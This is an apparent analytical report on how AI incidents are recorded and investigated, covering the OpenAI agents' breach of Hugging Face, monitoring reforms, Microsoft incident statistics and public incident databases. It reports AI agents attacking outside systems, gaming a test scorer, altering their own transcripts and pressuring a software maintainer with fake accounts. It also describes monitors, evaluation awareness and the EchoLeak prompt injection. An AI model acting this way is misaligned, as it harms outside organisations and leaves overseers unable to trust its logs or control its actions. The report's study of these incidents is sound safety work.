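Under another new rule, the most serious alerts from the systems that monitor models' reasoning and actions page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. This is probably the most important change, because the default is now to stop, whereas in June the test continued unless somebody found a reason to stop it.

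OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may well be true, but the company improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the result is a poor guide to how they will perform on an unfamiliar one. A human team had also traced an alert to the agents' message board two weeks before the breach. If the same staff had been paged again under the same rules, they might have responded the same way. The better monitoring would therefore not be of much use without the new default.

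Fried and Sabin report that the September announcement also added a way for anyone at OpenAI to flag a suspected case for review by the safety and alignment teams, who sort cases by how much investigation they need. The company aims to disclose cases within six business days if they are ready and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. More complex cases, generally those involving outside parties, take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay publication of the details. Employees can appeal to senior leaders if their case is turned down. Under these rules, the team that saw the message board in May could have reported it, but only if someone had thought it worth reporting.

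Later that month, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally, this documentation would become a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI's early guidelines include investigations of misalignment incidents. If the company holds to this, poor incident records could delay its own training, which would give people at OpenAI a practical reason to want good ones.

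OpenAI's statement *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release, and covers incident response and disclosure. A summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the research safeguards. Models train without an internet connection, and the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. Staff can also order research jobs to stop, and the models' output ends within 35 seconds.

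The automatic stop addresses the June problem more directly than the 35-second limit does. The on-call staff in June advised against halting the test, so the time it took to halt was not the problem. If the job had stopped by itself when an agent first reached the internet, staff would have had to decide whether to restart it, and people tend to ask more questions before restarting something than before letting it run.

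Most of these measures concern noticing, deciding and stopping. None of the four additions to the response plan specifies what responders should write down or who should check it. This information all comes from OpenAI's own descriptions of its plans and procedures, which its staff may not always follow, just as the financial company's staff did not always follow its written procedure.

### Incidents in Microsoft's AI services

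One dramatic breach is a weak basis for generalising about AI developers, partly because most incidents are much less dramatic. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024 in services such as Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft's customers use OpenAI's models. The general statistics cover hundreds of thousands of incidents, and the researchers read a smaller set of severe ones closely. Of the severe incidents, about half involved slow or failing service and another 36% were failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved invalid model output or a faulty content filter.

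People, such as engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the AI incidents. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7% and automatic monitors detected the rest. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the AI services being new, with nearly half still in development or preview, and partly to engineers having adapted the monitors from other kinds of service. The monitors for the AI services also raised more false alarms, 11.0% compared with 3.8% elsewhere.

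A monitor that opens a case can attach measurements and a link to a troubleshooting guide, while a customer may write only that the answers have become strange. Staff had to pass 14.3% of the human-reported AI incidents to another team, compared with about 9% of the monitor-reported ones. So more of the AI incidents probably start with a poorer description, although the researchers did not compare the quality of the two kinds of record.

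The study also has good evidence that engineers put restoring service first. Bugs in the code caused 21.5% of the severe AI incidents, but engineers resolved only 7.6% of incidents by changing code. Even if every code change fixed a bug that had caused an incident, engineers ended the disruption some other way in nearly two-thirds of the bug cases, for example by returning to an earlier version. Chen and colleagues explain that on-call engineers face tight deadlines and that writing, testing and releasing new code takes too long. This is sensible, since customers want the service back. The engineers may well have fixed the bugs properly later, but the study follows incidents only until the disruption ended, so it cannot show whether they did.

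The AI teams look better than their colleagues on another measure, having resolved 22.4% of incidents with improvised, one-off fixes, compared with 54.7% in the other services. They also took longer, averaging 1.12 units of time compared with 0.65. (Microsoft's policy did not allow the researchers to publish the actual times.) One would expect more improvisation from the AI teams if they simply cared more about speed and less about causes than everyone else. The researchers' explanation is that the AI incidents were harder to diagnose and needed more elaborate fixes.

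Microsoft's incident system has places for a description, the root cause, the steps taken and the engineers' discussion, and there are separate postmortem reports. The researchers had to classify the severe incidents by hand because the entries were full of free text, images and links. Two of them did this independently and agreed closely on causes, scoring 0.93 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They reported the best score from several rounds, so it slightly overstates their agreement. But two readers could hardly have agreed so well if the entries had contained almost no information about causes.

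These entries were not typical, because the smaller sample included only incidents with a detailed root cause analysis. That requirement excluded the records that would support the "thin records" claim. Chen and colleagues do not report how many severe incidents they excluded for this reason. That number would be the closest counterpart so far to the financial company's 27% for lessons learned, and Microsoft could presumably calculate it from the same database.

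## The view that public AI incident databases fail for a different reason

Entries in the public AI incident databases also contain little detail. One view is that responders' habits, such as rushing to restore service, have little to do with this, because the people who compile the databases almost never see what responders write.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the route into a public database as a funnel with six filters. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and make a record that survives. The record then has to reach someone who reports it, a database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit that database's definition of an incident. Better work by responders would improve detection, recognition and record-keeping, but even a good record produces no entry if it never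 leaves the company.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) has had this limitation from the start. US law requires the aviation industry to report accidents, but nobody had to report AI failures. According to its *Initial Collection Methodology*, the AIID therefore began with incidents notorious enough to reach the popular or research press. A research assistant took keywords from links two earlier collectors had compiled, searched Google for them, and read the promising results on the first three pages.

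### How an AIID entry is made

By mid-2026 the AIID had 1,460 incidents. Its editors now follow Atherton and McGregor's written procedure. Suppose a local newspaper reports that a delivery robot knocked over a cyclist.

1. Somebody submits the article. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from just 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in stories they happen to read, though some run keyword searches.
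2. An editor stores the article as evidence, with its original title, author, date and full text. Editors may remove advertisements and menus but must not reword the story.
3. The editor searches the database for the same event. If it is already there, the article joins the existing entry. Otherwise the editor opens a new one.
4. The editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, or some 80 words. It covers what happened, what part the AI played, who suffered, and any important immediate response.
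5. The editor chooses a date, preferably the day of the event. The article's publication date is the last resort.
6. The editor names the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved. If the newspaper did not say who built the robot, the editor may not guess.
7. The editor spends about a minute checking the entry against its source.

This validation is limited because the editor checks the entry against the article, but nobody checks the article against the robot's logs. The form has a field for what the robot did but none for why, and Atherton and McGregor tell editors to leave out technical claims that the sources do not establish. An editor who follows every rule will therefore often write an entry that does not give a cause. Handlers at the financial company could sometimes have filled in the fields they left blank, but this editor does not have the information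 to do so.

### How the OECD's monitor filters the news

The OECD's monitor depends on the news even more heavily. Each day its software processes events from one to four days earlier, according to the OECD. After language models label an event, another model writes the summary and other details from only three of the articles about it. The software selects these by their outlets' rank in their own countries, so a popular newspaper can be chosen over a trade journal whose reporter understands the technology. The software then finds the ten most similar summaries already in the monitor, and a model checks whether any of them describes the same event.

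The model writes the summary when the entry first goes up, so it works from articles published within days of the event, often before anyone has found the cause. The OECD warns that articles published after the four days are likely to end up as a separate event. Mengesha and colleagues point out that coverage of an incident can continue for months or years, so one incident may turn into several entries. Several incidents can also end up in one entry. In May 2026 the OECD listed a Human Rights Watch report about gig workers in nine countries as a single event in the United Kingdom.

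Even the monitor's rate of growth is uncertain. The OECD's methodology gives it as around ten incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. The total rose from about 14,857 in mid-May 2026 to about 18,935 when the OECD listed an event of 10 November, or roughly 23 a day.

### What the entries leave out

In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed the AIID, which they help run, when it had more than 750 incidents. Editors were often unsure what had caused the harm, how many people it had affected and how the system worked. For example, two accidents may involve the same model of car but have different causes, such as sudden braking on a highway and failure to identify a stop sign, and reports often lack the technical details to tell them apart.

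Even dates can be hard to establish. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families. It is unclear when the algorithm first influenced decisions, or when the harm ended, since many of the children went into foster care.

Paeth and colleagues distinguish between information that outsiders cannot get and information that nobody can get. A company may know which version of a model it was running and not disclose it. But if its logs did not cover the relevant behaviour, or somebody destroyed them, the company can't get the information either. They conclude that even mandatory reporting would leave gaps. This qualifies the view that databases are thin because companies don't share information, and it comes from people who would benefit if companies shared more.

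In *Why We Need to Know More*, Turri and Dzombak (2022) compared the fields in the AIID, the AIAAIC Repository, and Where in the World is AI?, a map of harmful and helpful systems. All three databases tended to record the sector and place of an incident but lacked critical information about causes, impacts and responses. The AIID's fields on the cause of harm recorded details such as whether somebody had probably intended it, which does not explain why a system failed. Turri and Dzombak wanted databases to record a system's inputs and outputs, the data used to train and test it, and any later changes. A developer may retrain a model after an incident, so the version an investigator examines may differ from the one involved in the incident.

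Databases can deal with missing causes by letting experts make informed guesses and label them as guesses. Pittaras and McGregor (2022) designed a taxonomy for the AIID called Goals, Methods and Failures. An annotator records what the system was for, which techniques it used, and which technical failure led to the harm. The annotator labels each of these "known" or "potential" and includes the relevant passage from the source and their reasoning. Other editors can later upgrade a "potential" cause to "known", or downgrade it, as evidence comes in. Paeth and colleagues report that 188 incidents had such annotations, about a quarter of the database at the time.

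The labels "known" and "potential" are useful only if people who analyse the data keep them separate when they count causes. Otherwise, they count guesses as known causes. The categories can also be too broad to act on. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of Luda, a Korean chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups. In the AIID's taxonomy, the cause is "distributional bias", roughly a skew in the data. With more information, an investigator might learn whether the instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers had caused the problem. If so, a developer could rewrite those instructions.

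Ezell and colleagues also list what an investigator would need to find the cause of an incident with an AI agent. It falls into three groups:

- activity logs, including the prompts, the outside information the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions and the times of each
- system documentation and access, including the exact version, its settings, a history of changes and, in serious cases, access to the model itself
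- information about tools, such as what a web browser or payment account allowed the agent to do, and any errors it returned.

They say that the AIID and the OECD's monitor contain none of these key items.

Accurate entries can also be hard to find. For *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) tried to use both databases to learn how AI affects workers in the United States. The OECD's monitor listed workers as affected in 600 incidents from January 2023 to August 2024. The AIID had no filter for workers, so Ledford downloaded all 721 of its incidents, searched the articles for words such as "hiring" and "workplace", and judged 57 incidents to be about labour. All six incidents that mentioned "scheduling" were relevant, but only 11 of the 33 that mentioned "compensation" were.

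Ledford concluded that neither database was detailed or reliable enough to support policy on protecting workers. Press coverage also seemed to give too much weight to some sectors, such as entertainment, because the Hollywood strikes had attracted so many articles. The OECD replaced its classification software about three months after Ledford collected the data, which may have fixed some of the problems with its labels, but the dependence on news remains.

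### Scoring the Nevada entry

The sepsis alert in Nevada makes a good test case, because the AIID's entry relies on a magazine article and readers can see what the editors did with it. On the four data quality dimensions, it does as follows:

- **Accuracy:** partly unknown. The date is wrong by a few years, as the editors disclose. Nobody at the AIID has checked the rest of the nurse's account against hospital records, so it may be entirely correct.
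- **Timeliness:** poor. The article appeared years after the event. Atherton and McGregor warn that a product can change substantially while keeping its name, so the entry may describe software that the hospital no longer uses.
- **Completeness:** good by the AIID's own standard, since a reader learns what happened, what the AI did, who was in danger and who intervened. It is poor by the standard of Ezell and colleagues.
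- **Consistency:** mixed. The editors followed their rules on dates, but those rules allow the same field to hold the day of the event in one entry and the day of publication in another.

Ezell and colleagues wrote their list for agents, and some items, such as written reasoning, may have no counterpart in a sepsis alert. Most of the others do, but the entry doesn't include them. It has no log of the patient data the system received or the score it produced. It does not identify the software version, the hospital's settings or any recent changes. It also has no technical account of how the alert was connected to the patient's records and to the protocol for giving fluids.

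These omissions leave several explanations open. The system may never have received the information that the patient was on dialysis, or it may have received it and given it too little weight. Or the alert may have been reasonable, and the fault lay in a protocol that went straight from an alert to fluids. Each explanation would call for a different repair by a different organisation.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes another AIID entry, about a sepsis predictor that made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. The developer's spokesperson replied that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. The hospital's settings could be particularly important here, because without them outsiders can't tell whether this explains the errors.

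### What thin entries are still good for

Richards and colleagues accept that the AIID has fallen short of its original aim, which was to help engineers avoid each other's mistakes the way aviation databases do. They argue that it is valuable instead for studying who answers for the harm. They analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 attached reports, including 48 incidents for which editors had tagged a public response.

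They found that knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. The same organisation had built and operated the system in almost 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a response. The developer and deployer were both unknown in 9.4% of all incidents, but in 29% of those with a response. Most of these involved deepfakes, and the people responding were parents, police and politicians. For instance, the articles about fake nude images of pupils that circulated at a New Jersey high school follow the reaction from a parent's first letter to calls for legislation. A legislator might learn a lot from this coverage, though it would teach an engineer little about image generators.

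Press articles are a good source for this purpose because much of the reaction is public. But with only 48 incidents, the gap between 45% and 33% is about six incidents, and the tags turned out to be unreliable.

Counting incidents is harder to defend, because a rising count may mean that AI systems have become more dangerous, that more people use them, or that journalists have become more interested. Mengesha and colleagues therefore propose using the databases only to set a lower limit on harm, because the true amount is at least what somebody has recorded. They then estimate the actual harm and the amount of use separately, and compare how fast each is growing.

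Their main example is conversations in which US users sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot encouraged these or failed to discourage them. They found two matching AIID entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of cases in those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because two of the 2025 entries were composites that covered many conversations. The OECD's monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and composites, three individual incidents remained, compared with one for 2024.

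They learned much more from figures that OpenAI had published on how often users show signs of suicidal planning and how well its models respond. Combining these with estimates of chatbot use, they put the number of harmful conversations at about 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. But total conversations in which people sought this kind of support rose faster, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from about 60% to about a third. This estimate rests on the big assumption that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and the researchers' own model gives only a 59% weight to the conclusion that use is growing while harm per use is falling. Still, one company's data was more informative than all the matching news reports, as the view about sourcing would predict.

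Trends may be more reliable than totals when a database's biases stay the same from year to year, since they largely cancel out, but the biases of these databases change. The OECD switched to language models in November 2024 and has been reclassifying older events to match. The AIID gained incidents from southeastern Europe when Atherton searched more news from there, which could happen without any change in the region itself.

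Dividing incident counts by the volume of AI news does not solve the problem either. According to *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), a conference talk, the number of reported incidents is rising but their rate relative to all AI-related events in the news is stable. The OECD says that incidents have fallen as a share of AI news. Neither figure measures risk, because more stories about AI companies' share prices would lower both without making any system safer.

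### Whether company accounts would fix the public record

A public entry may lack a cause because somebody at the company knows it but the public doesn't, which is a sourcing problem. It may also lack one because nobody at the company investigated the cause or wrote it down, which is a problem with the incident response. Sharing the company's records would fix the sourcing problem, but if the response was at fault, it would only show the public that the company has no record of the cause.

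The best evidence for a sourcing problem is a case where outsiders had access to the company. Richards and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Macrae of the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. Macrae could identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational ones, because regulators had investigated and published detailed reports. Most AIID entries have nothing comparable to draw on. But regulators also collect their own evidence, so the case shows the value of an investigation with access to the company more than the quality of its responders' records.

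The AIID has also tried asking companies for their own accounts of incidents. Schwartz (2022), in *Introducing AI Incident Responses*, announced a place for these in the database, modelled on the security industry's practice of reporting attacks so that others can defend themselves. By March 2025, editors had tagged 163 reports as responses, but Richards and colleagues found that 97% of these did not meet the AIID's definition of a response. Most were reactions from other people or remarks that companies had made to journalists.

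Only five were official responses. They included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch, and a report on a security robot that had collided with a toddler. Most companies stayed silent, as one would expect from a sourcing problem. The few that responded said they intended to learn and improve, but not what they were learning or what they would do differently, which is the information that matters for prevention. Outsiders cannot tell whether these companies had found the causes and kept them private or had not looked very hard.

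Security disclosures can have the same gap. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The user did not have to do anything. Researchers reported the flaw, Microsoft fixed it, and public advisories described what had happened. Ezell and colleagues note that the advisories omitted the sensitive details that would explain how and why the assistant followed the instructions. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the fix was adequate.

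Sometimes the company doesn't fully know the cause either. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. In its published explanation, the company could say only that several changes that had looked beneficial individually "may have played a part" when combined. Developers have a limited understanding of their models, so more careful notes might narrow down the possible causes but would not necessarily identify the right one.

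The evidence may also be gone by the time anyone asks for it. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic normally kept its customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, or for up to two years if it detected a policy violation, and that some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for no storage. These limits protect users' privacy, but if a newspaper first reveals an incident six months later, the company may have nothing left to share.

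Even a good company account would improve one of the two databases more than the other. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach has far more detail than a newspaper article could, and AIID editors can attach the full report, which would help anyone who opened it. But the description would still be about 500 characters long, and without a field for causes, researchers could not easily compare the breach with others.

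The OECD's monitor would probably benefit less. OpenAI published the technical report 36 days after it told the public about its part in the breach, long after the four-day window. Based on the OECD's description of its method, articles about the report would probably form a separate event and leave the original summary unchanged. The OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, which could help.

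For some incidents, no company account exists. When an anonymous scammer clones somebody's voice, there may be no response team and no internal record, and the tool may have worked as its developer intended. Better sharing by AI developers would add little to such entries, except perhaps the name of the tool.

Proposals for reform differ in which defect they address. The founder of the AI Incident Database now thinks the project is probably at an impasse unless companies' legal and engineering departments work together more closely. In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, presented at a NIST workshop in May 2026, Turri (2026) suggested a mandatory repository under federal oversight, with first-hand reports that officials could validate and investigate, and a channel through which engineers could report anonymously. An anonymous channel would help when a company knows the cause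 of an incident but won't publish it. When nobody has looked for the cause, engineers have much less to pass on, so the power to investigate matters more.

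## The view that AI developers can keep and use better records

AI developers get much of their record automatically, whereas the handlers at the financial company had to write theirs by hand, often with another case waiting. When an AI agent works on a task, the software running it normally saves a transcript of the agent's instructions, its actions and their results. With many current models, the transcript also includes a "chain of thought", the text in which the model reasons before it acts. Haste should matter less because nobody has to remember to fill in a field.

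Transcripts may help most in explaining why an incident happened, which is where the security records were weakest. Grispos could often establish what had happened at the company but not why. An AI agent often writes down an explanation before acting, which human attackers rarely do. Unlike an investigator dealing with a human attacker, a developer can also put the same model back into the same situation, change one detail and see whether it still misbehaves. If these reruns reveal a cause, the developer can change the training or turn the incident into a test for every later model.

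AI can also speed up the reading of incident records, which makes it easier to repair and learn at the same time. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended. By then staff had closed the holes, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They had also used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. The first models they tried didn't work because the providers' safety filters blocked requests full of attack commands, so they switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on their own computers.

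### Finding incidents in old transcripts

Stored transcripts let a company find incidents it missed at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

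Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

A security team with 188 handwritten forms could not have done anything like this. But the fourth incident dated from January, so the evidence had existed for about seven months before anyone noticed it. The first search, which relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, missed the set containing this case. Anthropic noticed the gap only because it was preparing material for outsiders.

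OpenAI had a similar experience after the Hugging Face breach. According to its technical report, staff reviewed the training of the model mainly responsible and found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common as training went on, and that the model had sometimes been rewarded for them. They also found that 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. These findings are much closer to a root cause than most of what the financial company recorded. However, much of the evidence was available during training, and OpenAI found the pattern only after the breach.

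### Three postmortems on the security form

Developers' published postmortems can also be compared with four fields from the financial company's form. The table covers OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's 2025 explanation of the update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem on three faults that made Claude's answers worse for several weeks. The last two describe more ordinary failures.

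| Field | Hugging Face breach | GPT-4o update | Three service faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Impossible tasks, very persistent agents, messages between agents, and flaws in shared software | Several training changes that together may have weakened the check on flattery | Misrouted requests, a server misconfiguration and a compiler bug |
| Impact | Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face server workers and downloaded four private code repositories | Kinds of harm, such as fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive acts, but no count of people harmed | Up to 16% of one model's requests misrouted in the worst hour |
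| Lessons | No single security control is enough, and long runs on hard tasks raise the risk | Testers' sense that something was off deserved more weight | Anthropic's quality tests missed problems that users had noticed |
| Preventive actions | Tighter isolation, wider monitoring, changes to training and new escalation rules | Tests for flattery, and the power to block a release over behaviour | More sensitive tests, run continuously on the live service, and better debugging tools |

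All three documents have something in every field, unlike most of the financial company's records. This comparison is only an illustration, because the companies wrote these documents for the public about failures that were already well known, whereas the 188 security records were everyday casework. A fair comparison would need records of consecutive incidents at an AI developer, including routine ones.

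Grispos's later test is whether somebody could act on an entry, and it separates the three better than counting fields does. The causes Anthropic reported are specific enough for an engineer to fix them and confirm the fix. OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4o is more tentative.

The report on the breach covers the models and the software well but has little about the people. It records that on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June but does not give their reasons. OpenAI says it is separately reviewing how it responds to misbehaviour in training and testing.

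### Two accounts of the same breach

Hugging Face published its own postmortem, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a month before OpenAI's. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, called it "extremely detailed". The postmortem covers about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July, which Hugging Face reconstructed from logs the agents had left on a code sandbox, an isolated space for running programs. An interactive replay also shows the actions in order.

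Forlini found OpenAI's report notably less technical than Hugging Face's, which is a few pages shorter but includes lines of code and evidence from the company's systems. OpenAI's is almost all text, with a timeline at the end, and leaves out the prompt OpenAI had given the agents. Someone defending a similar platform would probably learn more from Hugging Face's report.

OpenAI was better placed than Hugging Face to explain why the agents attacked, since it had their reasoning. Hugging Face did not even know which model was behind the attack when it first announced the breach. Even with the reasoning, accounts of the motive differ. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions to the test, but the outside researchers who reviewed the transcripts told Forlini that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so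 that they could fool it. Moving the solutions somewhere safer would help prevent such attacks if the agents wanted the solutions, but much less if they wanted to understand the scorer.

Neither company published everything it knew. In late September, a group of startup staff and AI safety researchers released *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, based on traces the agents had left on public websites. The group decoded more than 80,000 pieces of code and reported, among other things, that the agents had ignored a warning that the data was sensitive. It says none of its details had been public before, but this is slightly overstated, since OpenAI had already described some of the web services the agents combined to get around their restrictions.

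Hugging Face told the group that the code duplicated material from its own investigation, although the company had not known about the list of public links where the group found the code. So Hugging Face's internal record was apparently fuller than its published one.

### Replaying an incident

The best example of replay comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. In July 2026, AISI tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately left on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, described in AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026),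 the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

In the transcripts, Mythos 5 reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. If that reasoning was the real cause, developers could mostly solve the problem by making clear to the model which people are real.

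In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation by rebuilding the evaluation as a simulation and rerunning it. Mythos 5 again often concluded that its targets were simulated, but it gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. AISI found that telling it the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. The explanation in the transcripts was therefore incomplete at best, but someone who had read only the transcripts could easily have accepted it.

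None of the security studies tests a cause as well as this. Grispos could not rerun a past case with one fact changed. AISI has also acted on the incident, and its hacking tests no longer have internet access by default.

Replay has a serious weakness, though, because these replays were simulations and a model may behave better when it recognises that. Newer Claude models attacked less often in them, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If awareness explains it, good behaviour in a replay is poor evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

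A developer also can't replay an incident without the model. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI shut down the model that had done most of the damage and locked its files in restricted storage. This was a sensible precaution with a highly capable model that had just broken into another company, but it meant that outside investigators could not question the model, rerun it or experiment on it, although the transcripts survived.

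Replaying transcripts through a safeguard is easier because it doesn't require the original model. OpenAI ran a reviewing system from its coding product over a set of transcripts from the breach and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. The company also built a new test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate of such attacks could fall to less than 1% of its previous level when the model ran with the software and instructions that customers get. OpenAI can run this test on future models. Security teams rarely apply the lessons of an incident this directly.

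### Six days at OpenAI

Outside researchers had unusually close access to the records of the breach. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board. The three also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

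OpenAI expanded the reviewers' access because they kept finding gaps. It first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of steps in the intrusion. This search could easily miss agents that had used the board without attacking anyone. After the reviewers noted this limitation, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. To check how complete the collection was, the reviewers picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that had written each one. They estimate that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the board's relevant activity.

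These records were extremely complete by the financial company's standards, but most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and some stopped early. The individual actions had no timestamps, so the reviewers had to reconstruct the times.

The main difficulty was volume, as a single transcript was often millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. The reviewers had AI agents do most of the reading, which used roughly $400,000 in computing credits and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. Until their third visit, the reviewers thought that an important name referred to a phase of a project, when it was the name of an agent. The model they used for the analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also taken part in the breach, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

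Accounts differ on which dates the review covered. Forlini and a short summary of the findings by Greenblatt (2026) both give 7 to 13 July. The full report gives 26 June to 13 July, but adds that virtually all the data came from 7 July or later. Both ranges are defensible, the longer one as the formal scope and the shorter one as the period the reviewers could examine in practice.

The difference matters because the June alert falls between the two starting dates. The outsiders had very little data from June, and their remit excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident, its safeguards and its planned repairs. The longer period therefore misleadingly suggests that they examined that episode. Their report cannot show whether the notes from 27 June lacked detail or simply went unread.

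OpenAI also had some control over what the reviewers published. It could redact non-public information other than the general scope and terms of the review, and it limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The reviewers say they disclosed every redaction that mattered to their conclusions. They accepted no payment, but the computing credits were free. They also say they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their findings.

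These terms were not unusually restrictive. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto METR's whole review of that section. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR expects different terms in future.

### Records that the agents could change

Some agents tried to alter the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. To validate a transcript, an investigator therefore needs a second record that the agent could not change, such as a network log on a separate system or the records of the company it attacked.

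Hugging Face's records provided this check for parts of the breach. For instance, they matched the stolen credentials in OpenAI's files. Tracing messages from the board back to transcripts was also useful, but it was a less independent check because agents had access to the system that held the board.

The published accounts leave some doubt about how far the problem went. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if they concern different logs, but neither report makes clear whether they do. The reviewers noticed only alterations that were obvious experiments, and they acknowledge that they might have missed subtler ones.

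Security investigators have the same problem with human intruders who delete logs. The AI case is worse in one respect, because the agent's own transcript is often the main evidence. The AISI replays suggest that even in an unaltered transcript, the reasons a model writes down may not explain what it does.

### Private conversations

Privacy was a minor obstacle in these investigations because the transcripts came from tests and training runs, not customers. Anthropic also lists internal sources for its search of 481 million transcripts, such as its own hacking tests and training exercises.

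Investigating a problem in a public product is harder. In its September 2025 postmortem, Anthropic said that its privacy controls limit how and when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. These controls protected users but also kept engineers from examining the faulty answers they needed to trace the bugs. AI companies also often delete conversations after a fixed period, which makes investigation harder still. A developer with excellent records of a test that went wrong may therefore have poor records of harm to a customer.

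Anthropic responded in part by building tools for investigating users' complaints while protecting their privacy. A company could also ask affected users for permission to read their conversations, but this works only if it can identify them and they agree. The people who complain may not be representative of those affected.

### Which incidents get an investigation

The best-documented cases are a small and unusual selection. Hugging Face announced its breach before OpenAI knew of its own involvement, and AISI was running the test in which Mythos 5 misbehaved, so in both cases another organisation already knew of the incident. Companies do sometimes disclose incidents they find themselves, as Anthropic did with its four, but outsiders cannot tell how many others received only a brief note or no record. In May 2026 METR documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers had deliberately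 acted against their users' intentions. A review of each on the scale of the one at OpenAI would be expensive.

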